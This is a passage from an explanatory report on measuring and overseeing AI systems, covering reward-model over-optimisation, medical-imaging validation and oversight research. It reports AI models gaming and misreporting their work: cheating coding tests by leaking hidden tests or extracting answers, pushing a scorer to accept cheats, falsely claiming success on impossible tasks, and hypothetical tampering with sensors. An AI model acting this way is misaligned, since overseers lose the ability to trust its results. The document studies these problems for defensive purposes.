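Those experiments, at OpenAI, were the first careful measurements of what researchers call over-optimisation. Asking people to rate answers at every stage of training would have been too expensive, so the team used a large reward model instead. It compared pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model (the proxy) while tracking the large one's score (the "gold" score).

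They wrote *d* for the square root of the KL divergence and fitted two curves to the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gain = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constant α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β reflects how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = 2, which takes about 150 candidates, and returns to zero at *d* = 4, which would take about 24 million. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point for the same improvement, so distances are not comparable between the two methods.

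The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one.

Independent normal errors cannot explain the fall, since they only make the true gain smaller than the measured one. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer ones higher well past the point where length helps. The experiments also used the large reward model's preferences as the ground truth, so they leave out any harm from mistakes that human raters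 share.

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, and that correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation.

More preference data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each could reach. They derive a limit on the gain that grows with the square root of log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises that square root by only 41%. The formula fitted their smallest model's results very well (R² = 0.992), but plain log *M* did almost as well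 (0.990), so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula.

### Two equally accurate proxies that fail differently

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained two reward models on the same pool of comparisons, one based on Qwen and the other on Llama, two families of openly available language models. Each reward model judged about 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly. The researchers then used each one to train a small Qwen model and a small Llama model.

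Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score did not appear in the gold score, the average of two larger reward models. The gold score levelled off instead of falling, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty.

They also asked the models ordinary factual questions, and questions about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist.

| Language model and behaviour | Before this training | Trained with the Qwen proxy | Trained with the Llama proxy |
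|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: gave no answer to a factual question | 10% | 10% | 67% |
| Qwen: invented details about something nonexistent | 83% | 97% | 17% |
| Llama: gave no answer to a factual question | 21% | 10% | 98% |
| Llama: invented details about something nonexistent | 95% | 100% | 30% |

Neither proxy could check facts. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident details, so models trained with it learned to invent them more often. The Llama proxy gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent, and models trained with it learned to explain how to look something up instead of answering. These changes could not be predicted from the proxies' accuracy figures, which were identical.

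Both proxies also failed to penalise answers that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion. The models kept giving such answers, but not noticeably more often than before, because neither proxy scored them higher. Training tends to make an error more common if the proxy rewards it, but may leave its rate unchanged if the proxy only fails to penalise it.

The models had only one to two billion parameters, and the gold score was itself a proxy. A separate language model agreed with the gold score on about 86% of pairs, so some of the apparent gap between proxy and quality could be error in the gold score. Such error could not explain a change as large as the one in invented details.

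### A test result that depends on how cheating is scored

Optimisation can also make a model's abilities harder to measure. In June, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

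METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

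| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The first is probably too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly, and the last gives it credit for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts sounds like a fair compromise, but it left no data at all for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR relied partly on other benchmark results, supplied by OpenAI, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says that it did not change its conclusions as a result.)

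The results do not show what caused the cheating, and METR notes that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often it happens. Training with verifiable rewards is a plausible cause, since it would reinforce any exploit that raised the score. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a joint investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which found that OpenAI agents in a July security evaluation spent days trying to make the evaluation's scorer accept cheats.

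### Using several measurements

If one measurement is noisy, averaging several should help. In the example with 1,000 answers, the winner's true value rises from 2.3 with one measurement to about 2.6 with two and 2.9 with four, provided the measurements' errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the value never rises above about 2.6, the same as with two independent measurements, no matter how many are averaged.

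Averaging scores gives little protection against rare, extreme errors. With two scoring programs, a bug that adds 20 points in one of them still adds 10 to the average, which is enough to rank the answer first. Taking the lower of the two scores works better in this case, because an answer must then trigger both bugs to get an inflated score. If each bug affects one answer in 1,000 and the two are unrelated, only one answer in a million will trigger both.

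Real reward models are rarely this independent. When Wang and colleagues used the lower of two proxy scores as the reward, other language models judged the trained model's answers better than those from before training in 61.4% of comparisons, compared with 66.6% for a single proxy. The answers also became much longer. A length penalty did even worse, at 60.4%. The two proxies came from different model families, but they had learned from the same comparison data and neither could check facts, so they probably shared important errors.

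Occasional checks with a better measurement worked better. The researchers replaced the proxy score with the gold score for a random share of answers, and subtracted a penalty if the proxy score was too high by more than a set amount. They kept the expected penalty constant, so rarer checks carried larger penalties. Checking 20% of answers raised the win rate to 71.4%, while checking 2% raised it only to 67.2%. Frequent checks with small penalties may work better partly because a rare, very large penalty lets a few answers dominate training.

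Checking only the answers on which the two proxies disagreed most gave the highest win rate among these partial checks (73.1%), with less than half as many checks as the 20% condition. But a model could learn to avoid checks that follow a predictable rule. There was a small excess of answers, about 3.7%, just below the level of disagreement that triggered a check, though the difference from random checking could have been chance.

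### Stopping early

Since quality often rises before it falls, another remedy is to stop near the peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines this point formally as the level of optimisation beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy score still rises. In the example with the scoring bug, stopping at 100 answers instead of 1,000 would raise the average true value from about 1.0 to 1.6.

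The proxy score does not show where true quality peaks, so finding the peak requires some measurement of true quality. A KL penalty does not solve this problem. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it had much the same effect as stopping training early, and it did not improve the best true quality the model could reach at a given KL distance from its starting point.

A method can be too cautious about reward hacking, meaning a higher score that does not serve the target. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a variant of best-of-n that provably avoids reward hacking, but acknowledges that the variant may give up too much improvement in practice. *Best-of-Tails* instead adjusts the level of caution for each prompt, based on the tail of that prompt's scores. In its tests, this kept quality high with many candidates, where ordinary best-of-n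 got worse.

### Refreshing the proxy with expert judgement

Stopping early protects an improvement but does not extend it. To go further, developers can collect new judgements of the model's current answers, update the proxy and resume training. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If *k* rounds of training each cover an equal part of the distance *d*, the extra gain is:

β*d* log *k*

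Going from 4 rounds to 16 would therefore only double the extra gain. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, but the researchers did not test this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that later experiments found diminishing improvements from repeated updates.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested the approach on two tasks that no program can grade. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories of about 1,000 words. They trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan a first experiment for a research proposal on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.

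The "expert" was a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.1 or 4.5, which wrote a detailed review of an answer and scored the answer. The proxy was a copy of the weaker model acting as a grader. Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. Ye and Benton treated this as the maximum possible improvement and calculated what share of it each cheaper method achieved.

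They tried two main ways of updating the proxy. The first was rewriting the grader's instructions using the expert's reviews. The second was fine-tuning the grader (training it further) to write such reviews itself. The table also shows how many fewer expert reviews each method needed than direct training.

| Method | Share of improvement, stories | Share of improvement, research plans |
|---|---|---|
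| Original grader, stopping once the expert's scores fell | 8% | 39% |
| Rewritten instructions | Up to 35% (50 times fewer reviews) | About 35% (30 times fewer) |
| Fine-tuning with fewer reviews | About 80% (up to 20 times fewer) | 100% (10 times fewer) |
| Fine-tuning with the most reviews | 100% (3 times fewer) | 100% |

Fine-tuning the grader worked much better than changing its instructions. For research plans, new instructions were no better than keeping the original grader and stopping training in time. When a story grader learned only from the expert's numerical scores, over-optimisation followed within 200 training steps of every update. A grader trained only on the expert's written comments did as well as one trained on both comments and scores, given the same amount of data.

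Agreement between the grader and the expert fell during training, and an update raised it again. This supports the explanation that a proxy becomes less reliable as the model's answers move away from those the proxy learned from. But Ye and Benton studied only two tasks and ran each method once or twice, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Even with this reduction, training may require more reviews than human experts can provide. Rewriting the instructions for stories took about 3,000 reviews, which implies about 150,000 for direct training and 7,500 for the fine-tuning method that needs the fewest. If each detailed review took a person 20 minutes, 7,500 reviews would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

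The expert's score is also a proxy for the quality of a story or the usefulness of an experiment. When Ye and Benton trained directly on it for too long, the models' outputs collapsed into a narrow range, and they had to choose when to stop training. Recovering 100% of the improvement therefore means earning expert scores as high as direct training did, even if those scores contain systematic errors.

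## Checking a model whose signal people cannot see

If a network labels a neuron "dead" and every curator who looks at the same picture calls it live, accepting the network's label requires evidence from outside the picture. Looking at the picture again will not settle the disagreement. The network's confidence will not settle it either, because a network that has learned an instrument's systematic errors will be confident when it repeats them.

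### Four checks, from weakest to strongest

The easiest check is to compare the model's predictions with held-out readings from the instrument that supplied its labels. A good score on a properly separated test set rules out luck and shows that the picture contains something that predicts the reading, but the model may have learned the instrument's mistakes, so the score can't show that the reading is right.

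A second instrument can reveal those mistakes if its own errors have different causes. Suppose two sensors are each wrong about 10% of cells, for unrelated reasons. A network that has learned all of the first sensor's mistakes matches that sensor on 100% of cells but the second on only 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A network that is always right matches each sensor on 90%. Comparison with the first sensor therefore ranks the worse network higher, while comparison with the second ranks them correctly.

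For the neurons, whether the cell later breaks up is a better second measurement than another calcium-sensitive dye, which could fail in the same cells as the first. A second model is also not a good substitute for a second measurement. Liu and colleagues found that image classifiers tended to make the same mistakes even when they had learned from different workers' labels or used different network designs.

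Testing at new sites and on new populations rules out signals that exist only in one laboratory's equipment or one hospital's patients. The neuron network failed this check on human motor neurons, while EchoNext-Mini's AUC fell only slightly in Boston. A model that relies on a shortcut can still pass if the shortcut exists everywhere. If men have more advanced eye disease than women in every country, a network could use the disease to predict a patient's sex at any hospital.

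If researchers suspect that a model is using a shortcut, they can remove it by matching the groups on that factor. Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes related blindness risk prevention* (2026) describes a network that learned to tell sex from photographs of eyes with diabetic retinopathy. The researchers matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, severity of the disease and HbA1c, so the network could not rely on differences in any of these, though matching does not address differences that nobody thought of.

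The strongest of the four checks is to record the model's predictions first and then measure the true result for the cases it flags. The developers can't have adjusted the model to fit results that did not yet exist, and the researchers decide whom to test, so the labels need not be limited to patients whose doctors ordered the test. The eight-month EchoNext exercise recorded predictions first, but doctors still chose who had an ultrasound.

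Such a test can concentrate on disagreements. When there are only two possible answers, a case on which the model and the experts agree cannot favour either of them. Suppose they disagree on 150 of 1,000 patients, and a reliable test shows that the model is right about 100 of those and the experts about 50. The model is then five percentage points more accurate on the full 1,000, and nobody has had to test the other 850. (Those 850 would still be needed to find out how accurate either of them is overall.)

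### What altering the input can add

Altering the input, as in the region-erasing tests on neurons, shows only what a model's answer depends on, whereas the other checks measure whether the answer is right. A model can rely on the right part of the image and still give the wrong answer.

Erasing one region of an image at a time works best when the signal is in one place. *Reading Race* (2021) reports that networks could still predict patients' self-reported race from medical images that researchers had corrupted, cropped or covered with noise. A signal that remains after all of these changes is probably spread across the image or present in several forms, so erasing single regions may reveal little.

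A model's cue may also turn out to be one that people already know. Attia, Lerman and Friedman (2021), in *Deep neural networks learn by using human-selected electrocardiogram features and novel features*, conclude that networks reading electrocardiograms use both features that people had already chosen and new ones. Finding a known feature makes a model's answers easier to believe, but failing to find one is weak evidence against a model that has passed the other checks.

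### Bounding accuracy without true labels

Xu and colleagues show that, even without an instrument, annotators' labels can support a claim that a model is more accurate than the average annotator, under two assumptions. The method calculates the highest accuracy the annotators could have and the lowest accuracy the model could have, then checks whether the model's is higher.

The limit on the annotators comes from how often they agree. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as both are right. The first assumption is that when one annotator is right, another is at least as likely to be right as usual. It follows that:

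P(*i* and *j* agree) ≥ P(both right) ≥ P(*i* right) × P(*j* right)

Averaging this over all pairs of *K* annotators, including each annotator paired with themselves, gives an upper bound *U*:

average accuracy of the annotators ≤ *U* = √[(1/*K*²) × sum over all *i* and *j* of P(*i* and *j* agree)]

The limit on the model comes from how often it matches the annotators' combined label, usually a majority vote:

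accuracy of the model ≥ *L* = P(model matches the vote)

A model can get credit for matching a vote that is wrong. The second assumption therefore requires that, when the vote is wrong, the model gives the true answer at least as often as it repeats the vote's mistake. Its correct answers in these cases then make up for the credit it gets for copying mistakes.

Suppose five annotators label pictures as live or dead, and any two of them agree on 80% of the pictures. Five of the 25 pairs in the formula match an annotator with themselves, so their agreement is 1. The average is (5 × 1 + 20 × 0.8)/25 = 0.84, and its square root is about 0.917. The annotators' average accuracy is therefore at most 91.7%. If a model matches their vote on 95% of the pictures, it is at least 95% accurate, so it is more accurate than the average annotator.

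These percentages come from a sample, so the method also calculates a minimum confidence in the result. In this example, that minimum would be above 99.9% with 10,000 pictures but below 30% with 1,000.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to published results on language tasks. In one task, SNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The bound for the average annotator was 90.4%, and the model SemBERT matched the combined labels 91.9% of the time. They report 99.99% confidence that the model was better, but that figure uses a smaller bound of 87.9%, which doesn't count each annotator's pairing with themselves and is guaranteed to hold only if all the annotators are equally accurate. With the 90.4% bound, the same method gives about 70% confidence.

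The method compares the model with an average annotator. It gives no upper bound on the accuracy of the best annotator or of the majority vote, so it cannot show that a model beats either.

### When annotators share their mistakes

The second assumption is the most likely to fail. For example, a large group of annotators might label a set of pictures, 30% of which contain a misleading feature. On those pictures, each annotator is wrong 70% of the time, so the majority vote is nearly always wrong, and the model has learned to copy it. On the rest, each annotator is right 90% of the time, the majority vote is nearly always right, and the model is right 92% of the time.

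| | Calculated from the labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average annotator | At most 86% | 72% |
| Model | At least 94% | 64% |

The method would certify the model as better than people, although the model is eight points worse. More pictures would only increase confidence in this wrong conclusion, and more annotators would not correct it.

To test their assumptions, Xu and colleagues asked ten people to name the most common colour or shape in each of 100 generated pictures for which a program supplied the correct answer. Both assumptions held. On pictures where the annotators' combined answer for shape was wrong, the better of two models was right 89.5% of the time and the weaker one 57.9%. But these models were trained on generated pictures, so their training didn't teach them people's mistakes. Models for language tasks usually learn from human labels, so they are much more likely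 to share those mistakes.

The assumption can fail even for a model trained on measured labels. In the neuron experiment, the network and the curators' consensus were both wrong on just over 9% of the pictures. If the consensus was wrong on 15% in total, the network was also wrong in about three fifths of those cases. It would then have agreed with the consensus on about 93% of the pictures, so scoring it against the consensus would have overstated its accuracy, which was 90.3% against the sensor.

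Xu and colleagues sensibly recommend collecting a small set of true labels wherever possible to check the method's assumptions. The pictures on which the vote is wrong matter most. But a laboratory that can obtain true labels for a random sample could also use them to compare the model and the annotators directly. The method is most useful as an inexpensive first test, or for old datasets where nobody can collect true labels anymore.

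### Teaching doctors what the network had found

If a model has found a real signal, people may be able to learn it. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried this with the sex differences in eye photographs that had surprised eye doctors. They trained a network of the same design as the neuron network, using only photographs of healthy eyes so that it could not rely on illnesses more common in one sex. They had only 4,746 photographs in total, including those for testing. The network's AUC was 0.66 on photographs from one source and 0.73 on those from another. A copy trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

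The researchers then used two methods to form hypotheses about what the network had learned. Importance maps highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The other method gradually changed a photograph to make the network more confident that it showed a male or female eye. The "male" versions gained thick, tube-like structures resembling vessels, and their optic discs became sharper.

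Such images are open to interpretation, so the researchers treated them only as a source of hypotheses. They wrote down 14 measurable differences, such as "male eyes have more vessel branches", and tested them on 100 new photographs. Nine were statistically significant, and five of those held up in another 400 photographs. In male eyes, the vessels were longer in total, had more branches and more nodes, and covered more of the upper outer quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker.

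The second round of testing was essential because picking the largest differences from a small sample tends to exaggerate them. The difference in the number of branches was about 1.07 standard deviations in the first 100 photographs, but only 0.27 in the next 400.

Next, the researchers tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of eye photographs. Each person saw 100 pairs of photographs, one male and one female, and chose the male eye in each pair. They then trained for about 15 minutes, with a short presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback. After the training, they repeated the test without feedback.

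| Group | Before training | During practice | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| People without experience | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Neither group could do the task beforehand, and the ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage afterwards. People ended up about as accurate as the small network. The two scores are comparable because AUC also measures how often a male eye is correctly distinguished from a female one. Delavari and colleagues consider the similar scores consistent with people having learned everything the network had. That is possible, but people could have reached a similar score using different cues.

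The study also cannot show how much the descriptions contributed, because no group practised without them. The confirmed differences were small. Men's eyes averaged 349 nodes and women's averaged 333, with a standard deviation of about 55 in each group. If the counts follow a normal distribution, always choosing the eye with more nodes would be right about 58% of the time. People did better than this, so they must have combined several cues, and they may have learned some undescribed cues from the practice pairs. Scores fell after practice, when the feedback stopped, perhaps because the practice pairs were easier.

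The trained doctors still missed most of the signal. They chose correctly 66% of the time, while the network of Poplin and colleagues, which had an AUC of 0.97, would choose correctly about 97% of the time on a similar set of pairs. Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute quotes Ipek Oruç, who led the study that trained the doctors, as saying that the gap means there are more differences to discover. The photographs must contain more information than the doctors used, but people may not be able to learn to see it.

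### Untaught signals and imperceptible ones

An untaught signal is one that people can see but have never had a reason to look for. Delavari and colleagues mention the example of telling the sex of day-old chicks, which professionals spend years learning to do. Researchers identified a simple distinguishing feature that beginners could see once it was explained to them, and the beginners soon did as well as the professionals.

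A model can help people find the signal. In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (2018), Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues automatically highlighted the parts of an image that determined its category, and people learned difficult categories better than with existing teaching methods. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019) describes a similar aid for telling bird species apart, which shows the region of a picture, such as the beak or neck, that led the model to choose one species instead of another. People who saw these explanations along with training examples did better than those who saw only the examples.

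Highlighting the part of an image that a model used does not help people check the model if they can see nothing unusual there. *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations* (2021) found that networks that detect computer-generated faces relied on many features too fine for people to perceive. The researchers instead trained a network to rely on visible cues, and its explanations agreed better with people's intuitions. Training a model this way makes it easier to check, but may also discard the part of the signal that gave the model its advantage.

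People can probably describe and measure many signals that they cannot judge reliably by eye. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that a simple formula predicted sex in young adults with an AUC of 0.78, using measured features of eye photographs such as the paths of blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it. Delavari and colleagues warn that the original study tested about 40 features on the same data without correcting for the number of tests, so some of them may be false positives. The formula's performance still suggests that people can describe more of the signal than doctors could use after 15 minutes' training. For example, a doctor may know that female eyes tend to reflect slightly more green light but still need software to measure the difference.

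If people improve with training, the signal is therefore perceptible, but a lack of improvement does not prove that it is imperceptible. La Greca and colleagues' experts failed to recognise drug-treated cells after studying 500 examples, perhaps because they could not see the difference or because nobody had told them where to look. Changing the display is a useful further test, as the dense spot in dead neurons showed.

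### When a human review helps

Having a person check a model's answers, as organisations often plan to do, can easily make the results worse if the model is more accurate than the person and both use the same input. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, a reviewer gets 800 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 260 cases, with the model right in 180 and the reviewer in 80. If the reviewer's answer is always used, accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. The cardiologists who saw EchoNext's score overruled it less often than the reviewer in this example, but they still did worse than the model alone.

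Now suppose the reviewer decides only the 100 cases in which the model is least confident. If the model would get 55 of them right and the reviewer 75, accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. Liu and colleagues found that models' confidence strongly predicted their own accuracy on small photographs but hardly predicted people's. A person and a model together were more accurate than either alone or than two models together.

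Reviewing only the cases where the model has low confidence will miss its confident mistakes, such as those caused by a shortcut. A reviewer is more likely to catch these if they have information that the model lacks. A doctor may know that the patient has an artificial valve, or a technician may notice that the electrodes are in the wrong places. Review can therefore be valuable even when the reviewer would be less accurate than the model using the image alone.

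Human review is most likely to do harm when the reviewer relies on a misleading cue. A curator who sees long neurites on a cell will probably be sure that the neuron is alive, and will overrule the network in the cases where it has an advantage. The curator's confidence doesn't prevent this mistake, since the misleading cue produces that confidence. Teaching reviewers about the cue may help if they can perceive it.

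An organisation can measure whether its reviewers help by having them record their own answers before seeing the model's, then obtaining a reliable measurement for a random sample of the cases in which they overruled the model. With two possible answers, review improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrulings are correct. The threshold changes if one mistake is worse than the other. If missing a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, changing "healthy" to "ill" is worthwhile when more than one in ten of those changes is correct.

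Checking individual cases cannot show that a model's errors follow a signal people cannot see. *Reading Race* warns that if a model detected race in images and used it to misclassify Black patients, radiologists looking at the same images would be unable to tell. A reviewer might notice some of the wrong diagnoses but not what they had in common. To find the pattern, a hospital would have to compare the model's error rates between groups of patients, using test results or later outcomes that do not depend on anyone's reading of the image.

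## Overseeing AI on tasks people cannot judge

A cardiologist who doubts EchoNext's warning can order an ultrasound, but many tasks people hope to delegate to AI have no equivalent test. For example, a developer might ask a model to assess whether a new training method makes AI systems safer, and the people who rate its report may be unable to tell a careful assessment from a superficial one. They then reward whatever they can recognise as good, so an easy-to-read but superficial report may earn better ratings than a careful one, just as an answer with invented citations can.

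In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about experiments from his time at OpenAI, Leike (2024) reduces the problem to a yes-or-no question that has a true answer, but one that developers usually cannot obtain. One of his examples is whether anyone was harmed during an AI agent's long series of actions.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task "crisp" if it has clear criteria for success and "fuzzy" if it does not. People can still supply good labels for some fuzzy tasks. For example, nobody can write down the exact rule for recognising a bus in a photograph, but people do it reliably. Fuzzy tasks are harder when human judgement is systematically wrong, because a model trained on people's ratings can learn their errors.

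### What an overseer can measure

Some of an overseer's questions have an instrument that can answer them, at least in part.

| What the overseer wants to know | Possible measurement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code run? | Run it | Whether it does what the user wanted |
| Did the model do the experiments it describes? | Compare its report with the computer's logs | Whether those experiments tested the claim |
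| Can a reviewer find mistakes? | Plant some and count how many the reviewer finds | Whether the reviewer would find other kinds of mistake |
| Is this research sound? | No agreed instrument, though attempts to repeat it can test some of its claims | Whether the conclusion follows from the results |
| Is the model honest where nobody can check? | None | How it behaves on questions without known answers |

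A program can check some of what makes research sound. It can rerun the analysis, recompute the statistics and confirm that the figures match the data. A person still has to decide whether the experiment could have shown what the report concludes. An overseer who uses the program's checks to measure the soundness of the research as a whole makes the same kind of mistake as the health systems that used spending to measure illness.

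Other questions could be answered by a measurement that nobody would want to make. Leike points out that he would not want to let an agent carry out its actions just to find out whether they harm someone.

An overseer can partly measure a model's honesty by setting tasks where the truth is known in advance. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests that used impossible coding tasks, so any claim of success had to be false and no rater had to judge it. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. But a model that admits it failed an impossible coding task may still overstate what its research shows.

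### Planting flaws to make labels

The overseer can also create labels by adding mistakes to answers. In Leike's version, which he calls a "tamper", somebody inserts a flaw into an answer and records where it is. The altered answer is most likely worse than the original, so the pair has a label even though nobody knows how good the original was.

OpenAI used this method to train a critic, a model that points out flaws in other models' work. People inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers to coding questions and described each bug. The researchers then trained the critic to write helpful criticism of the altered answers. The critic caught more of the planted bugs than ChatGPT did. Leike estimates that getting the same improvement from pre-training would have taken roughly 30 times more computing power.

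This test used the same kind of bugs as the training, so the critic had an advantage. In a harder test, people judged model-written code with no planted bugs. The labels came from running the code against test cases, but the people could not run it or write tests. They were more accurate on average with the critic's help, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The share of planted bugs a reviewer finds may therefore be a poor estimate of the share of natural bugs they find. Suppose an overseer plants 50 bugs in a large program, and a reviewer finds 40 of them (80%) along with 20 bugs that nobody planted. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the program had about 25 natural bugs and about five remain. But the reviewer would get the same results if the program had 50 natural bugs and they found only 40% of them, which would leave 30.

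Leike warns that the choice of flaws matters a great deal and that natural-looking flaws are hard to make. A person who plants a bug usually changes a few lines of a working program, whereas a model that misinterprets the task may write a program that is consistent but wrong throughout. A critic could also learn a shortcut, such as spotting a line in a different style from the rest.

One remedy is to train a model to produce subtle flaws. In another OpenAI experiment that Leike describes, an "honest" model tried to solve school mathematics problems correctly, while a "sneaky" one tried to write wrong solutions that looked right. A third, smaller model learned to tell the two kinds of solution apart. As training progressed, people who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became more accurate. When the researchers instead rewarded a model only for correct answers, people became less accurate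 at judging its solutions.

A verifiable reward can thus make a model's work harder for people to check, even on problems they can solve themselves. In the game with the sneaky model, the honest model also performed well below the level it could otherwise have reached. Leike suggests letting the model work out the answer privately before it writes a readable solution, but the team had not tried this.

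### Reporting the fact behind a measurement

Perhaps the model could be trained to report when a measurement is misleading. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning program uses these predictions to choose actions that lead to a future that looks good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. To predict those pictures correctly, the model has to take the tampering into account, but the pictures do not show it. The problem is how to train the model to report what it has represented.

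In a report, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes the core difficulty as learning to translate between an AI's model of the world and a person's.

The obvious approach is to train the model to correctly answer many questions with known answers. It can do this either by reporting the facts or by predicting what a person who saw the camera pictures would believe. Both methods give the same answer whenever people are right, so the training data cannot distinguish them.

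Mistakes in the training data favour the second method, because a model that predicts people's beliefs also matches the labels that people got wrong because of misleading camera footage. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* illustrates the danger with an imaginary model that predicts people's beliefs. It says yes when a person asks whether it is now completely honest, and it blames all problems on the person's political enemies when asked for a profound insight.

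It is also uncertain how much a model has to represent. If someone plays an old recording into a camera, a model can predict the picture from the recording alone, so it needs to represent that the camera is showing a recording, but not what is happening in the room. Getting the model to report the recording would still be enough to alert an overseer.

#### Benchmarks for detecting tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns this problem into four experiments. The simplest uses short computer programs in which a "vault" starts with a "diamond" inside. A robber's code and a protector's code both act on the vault, and then three checks test for a diamond's shine, hardness and name. The robber's code might replace the diamond with an equally hard rock, while other code changes the shine and name checks so that they always pass.

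The researchers divided the examples into two sets. In the trusted set, tampering was impossible, so the checks were always right. In the untrusted set, the model received only the results of the checks. All three checks were positive in half of these training examples, and a fifth of that half had no diamond. The researchers aimed to score examples with a real diamond higher than those that only appeared to have one, without using any true labels from the untrusted set.

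The other experiments used stories about an AI that might deceive an auditor, instructions for rewriting a text, and computer functions that might pass their tests while being wrong. One technique looked for cases in which the checks disagreed, since these often result from failed tampering. It trained a classifier to recognise signs of these failed attempts in the model's internal activity, then looked for the same signs in cases where all the checks were positive.

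This technique worked best on the stories, but was still far less accurate than a model trained on the true labels. Several techniques also beat simple methods on the diamond programs, though the paper is inconsistent about whether they came close to the model trained on true labels. On the computer functions, which most resemble a problem that developers already face, none of the special techniques beat simple ones. The underlying model predicted the test results poorly there, so it may have contained little information for the techniques to extract.

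These were early experiments with small models, and Roger and colleagues constructed the tampering themselves instead of training a model that tampers. Looking for failed attempts also works only if some attempts fail, and a very capable system might rarely fail.

### Training a strong model with a weak one

Weak-to-strong training is another way to study supervisors who make mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small language model, so that they could compare the result with true labels. Their method at OpenAI had three steps:

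1. Train a weak model on true labels, then use it to label new examples.
2. Train a strong model on the weak model's labels, including its mistakes.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on true labels, to show what it could achieve with perfect supervision.

They summarised the result as the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model with true labels − weak model)

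If the weak model is 60% accurate, the strong model trained on its labels is 72% accurate, and the strong model trained on true labels is 80% accurate, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as true ones.

When the gap between the weak model and the ceiling is small, the PGR can make small differences in accuracy look large. With a weak model at 70% and a ceiling of 74%, one extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.25 to the PGR. The PGR also doesn't show which mistakes remain. A model with a PGR of 0.95 could still be unsafe if its remaining errors were all on dangerous requests.

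When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, the PGR on language tasks was typically about 0.5. It rose to nearly 0.8 when the researchers encouraged the strong model to make confident predictions, even when these contradicted the weak model's labels. Results were much worse for reward models. Leike considers this some evidence that training on human ratings will not scale to models much more capable than people, though he describes this argument as reasoning by analogy.

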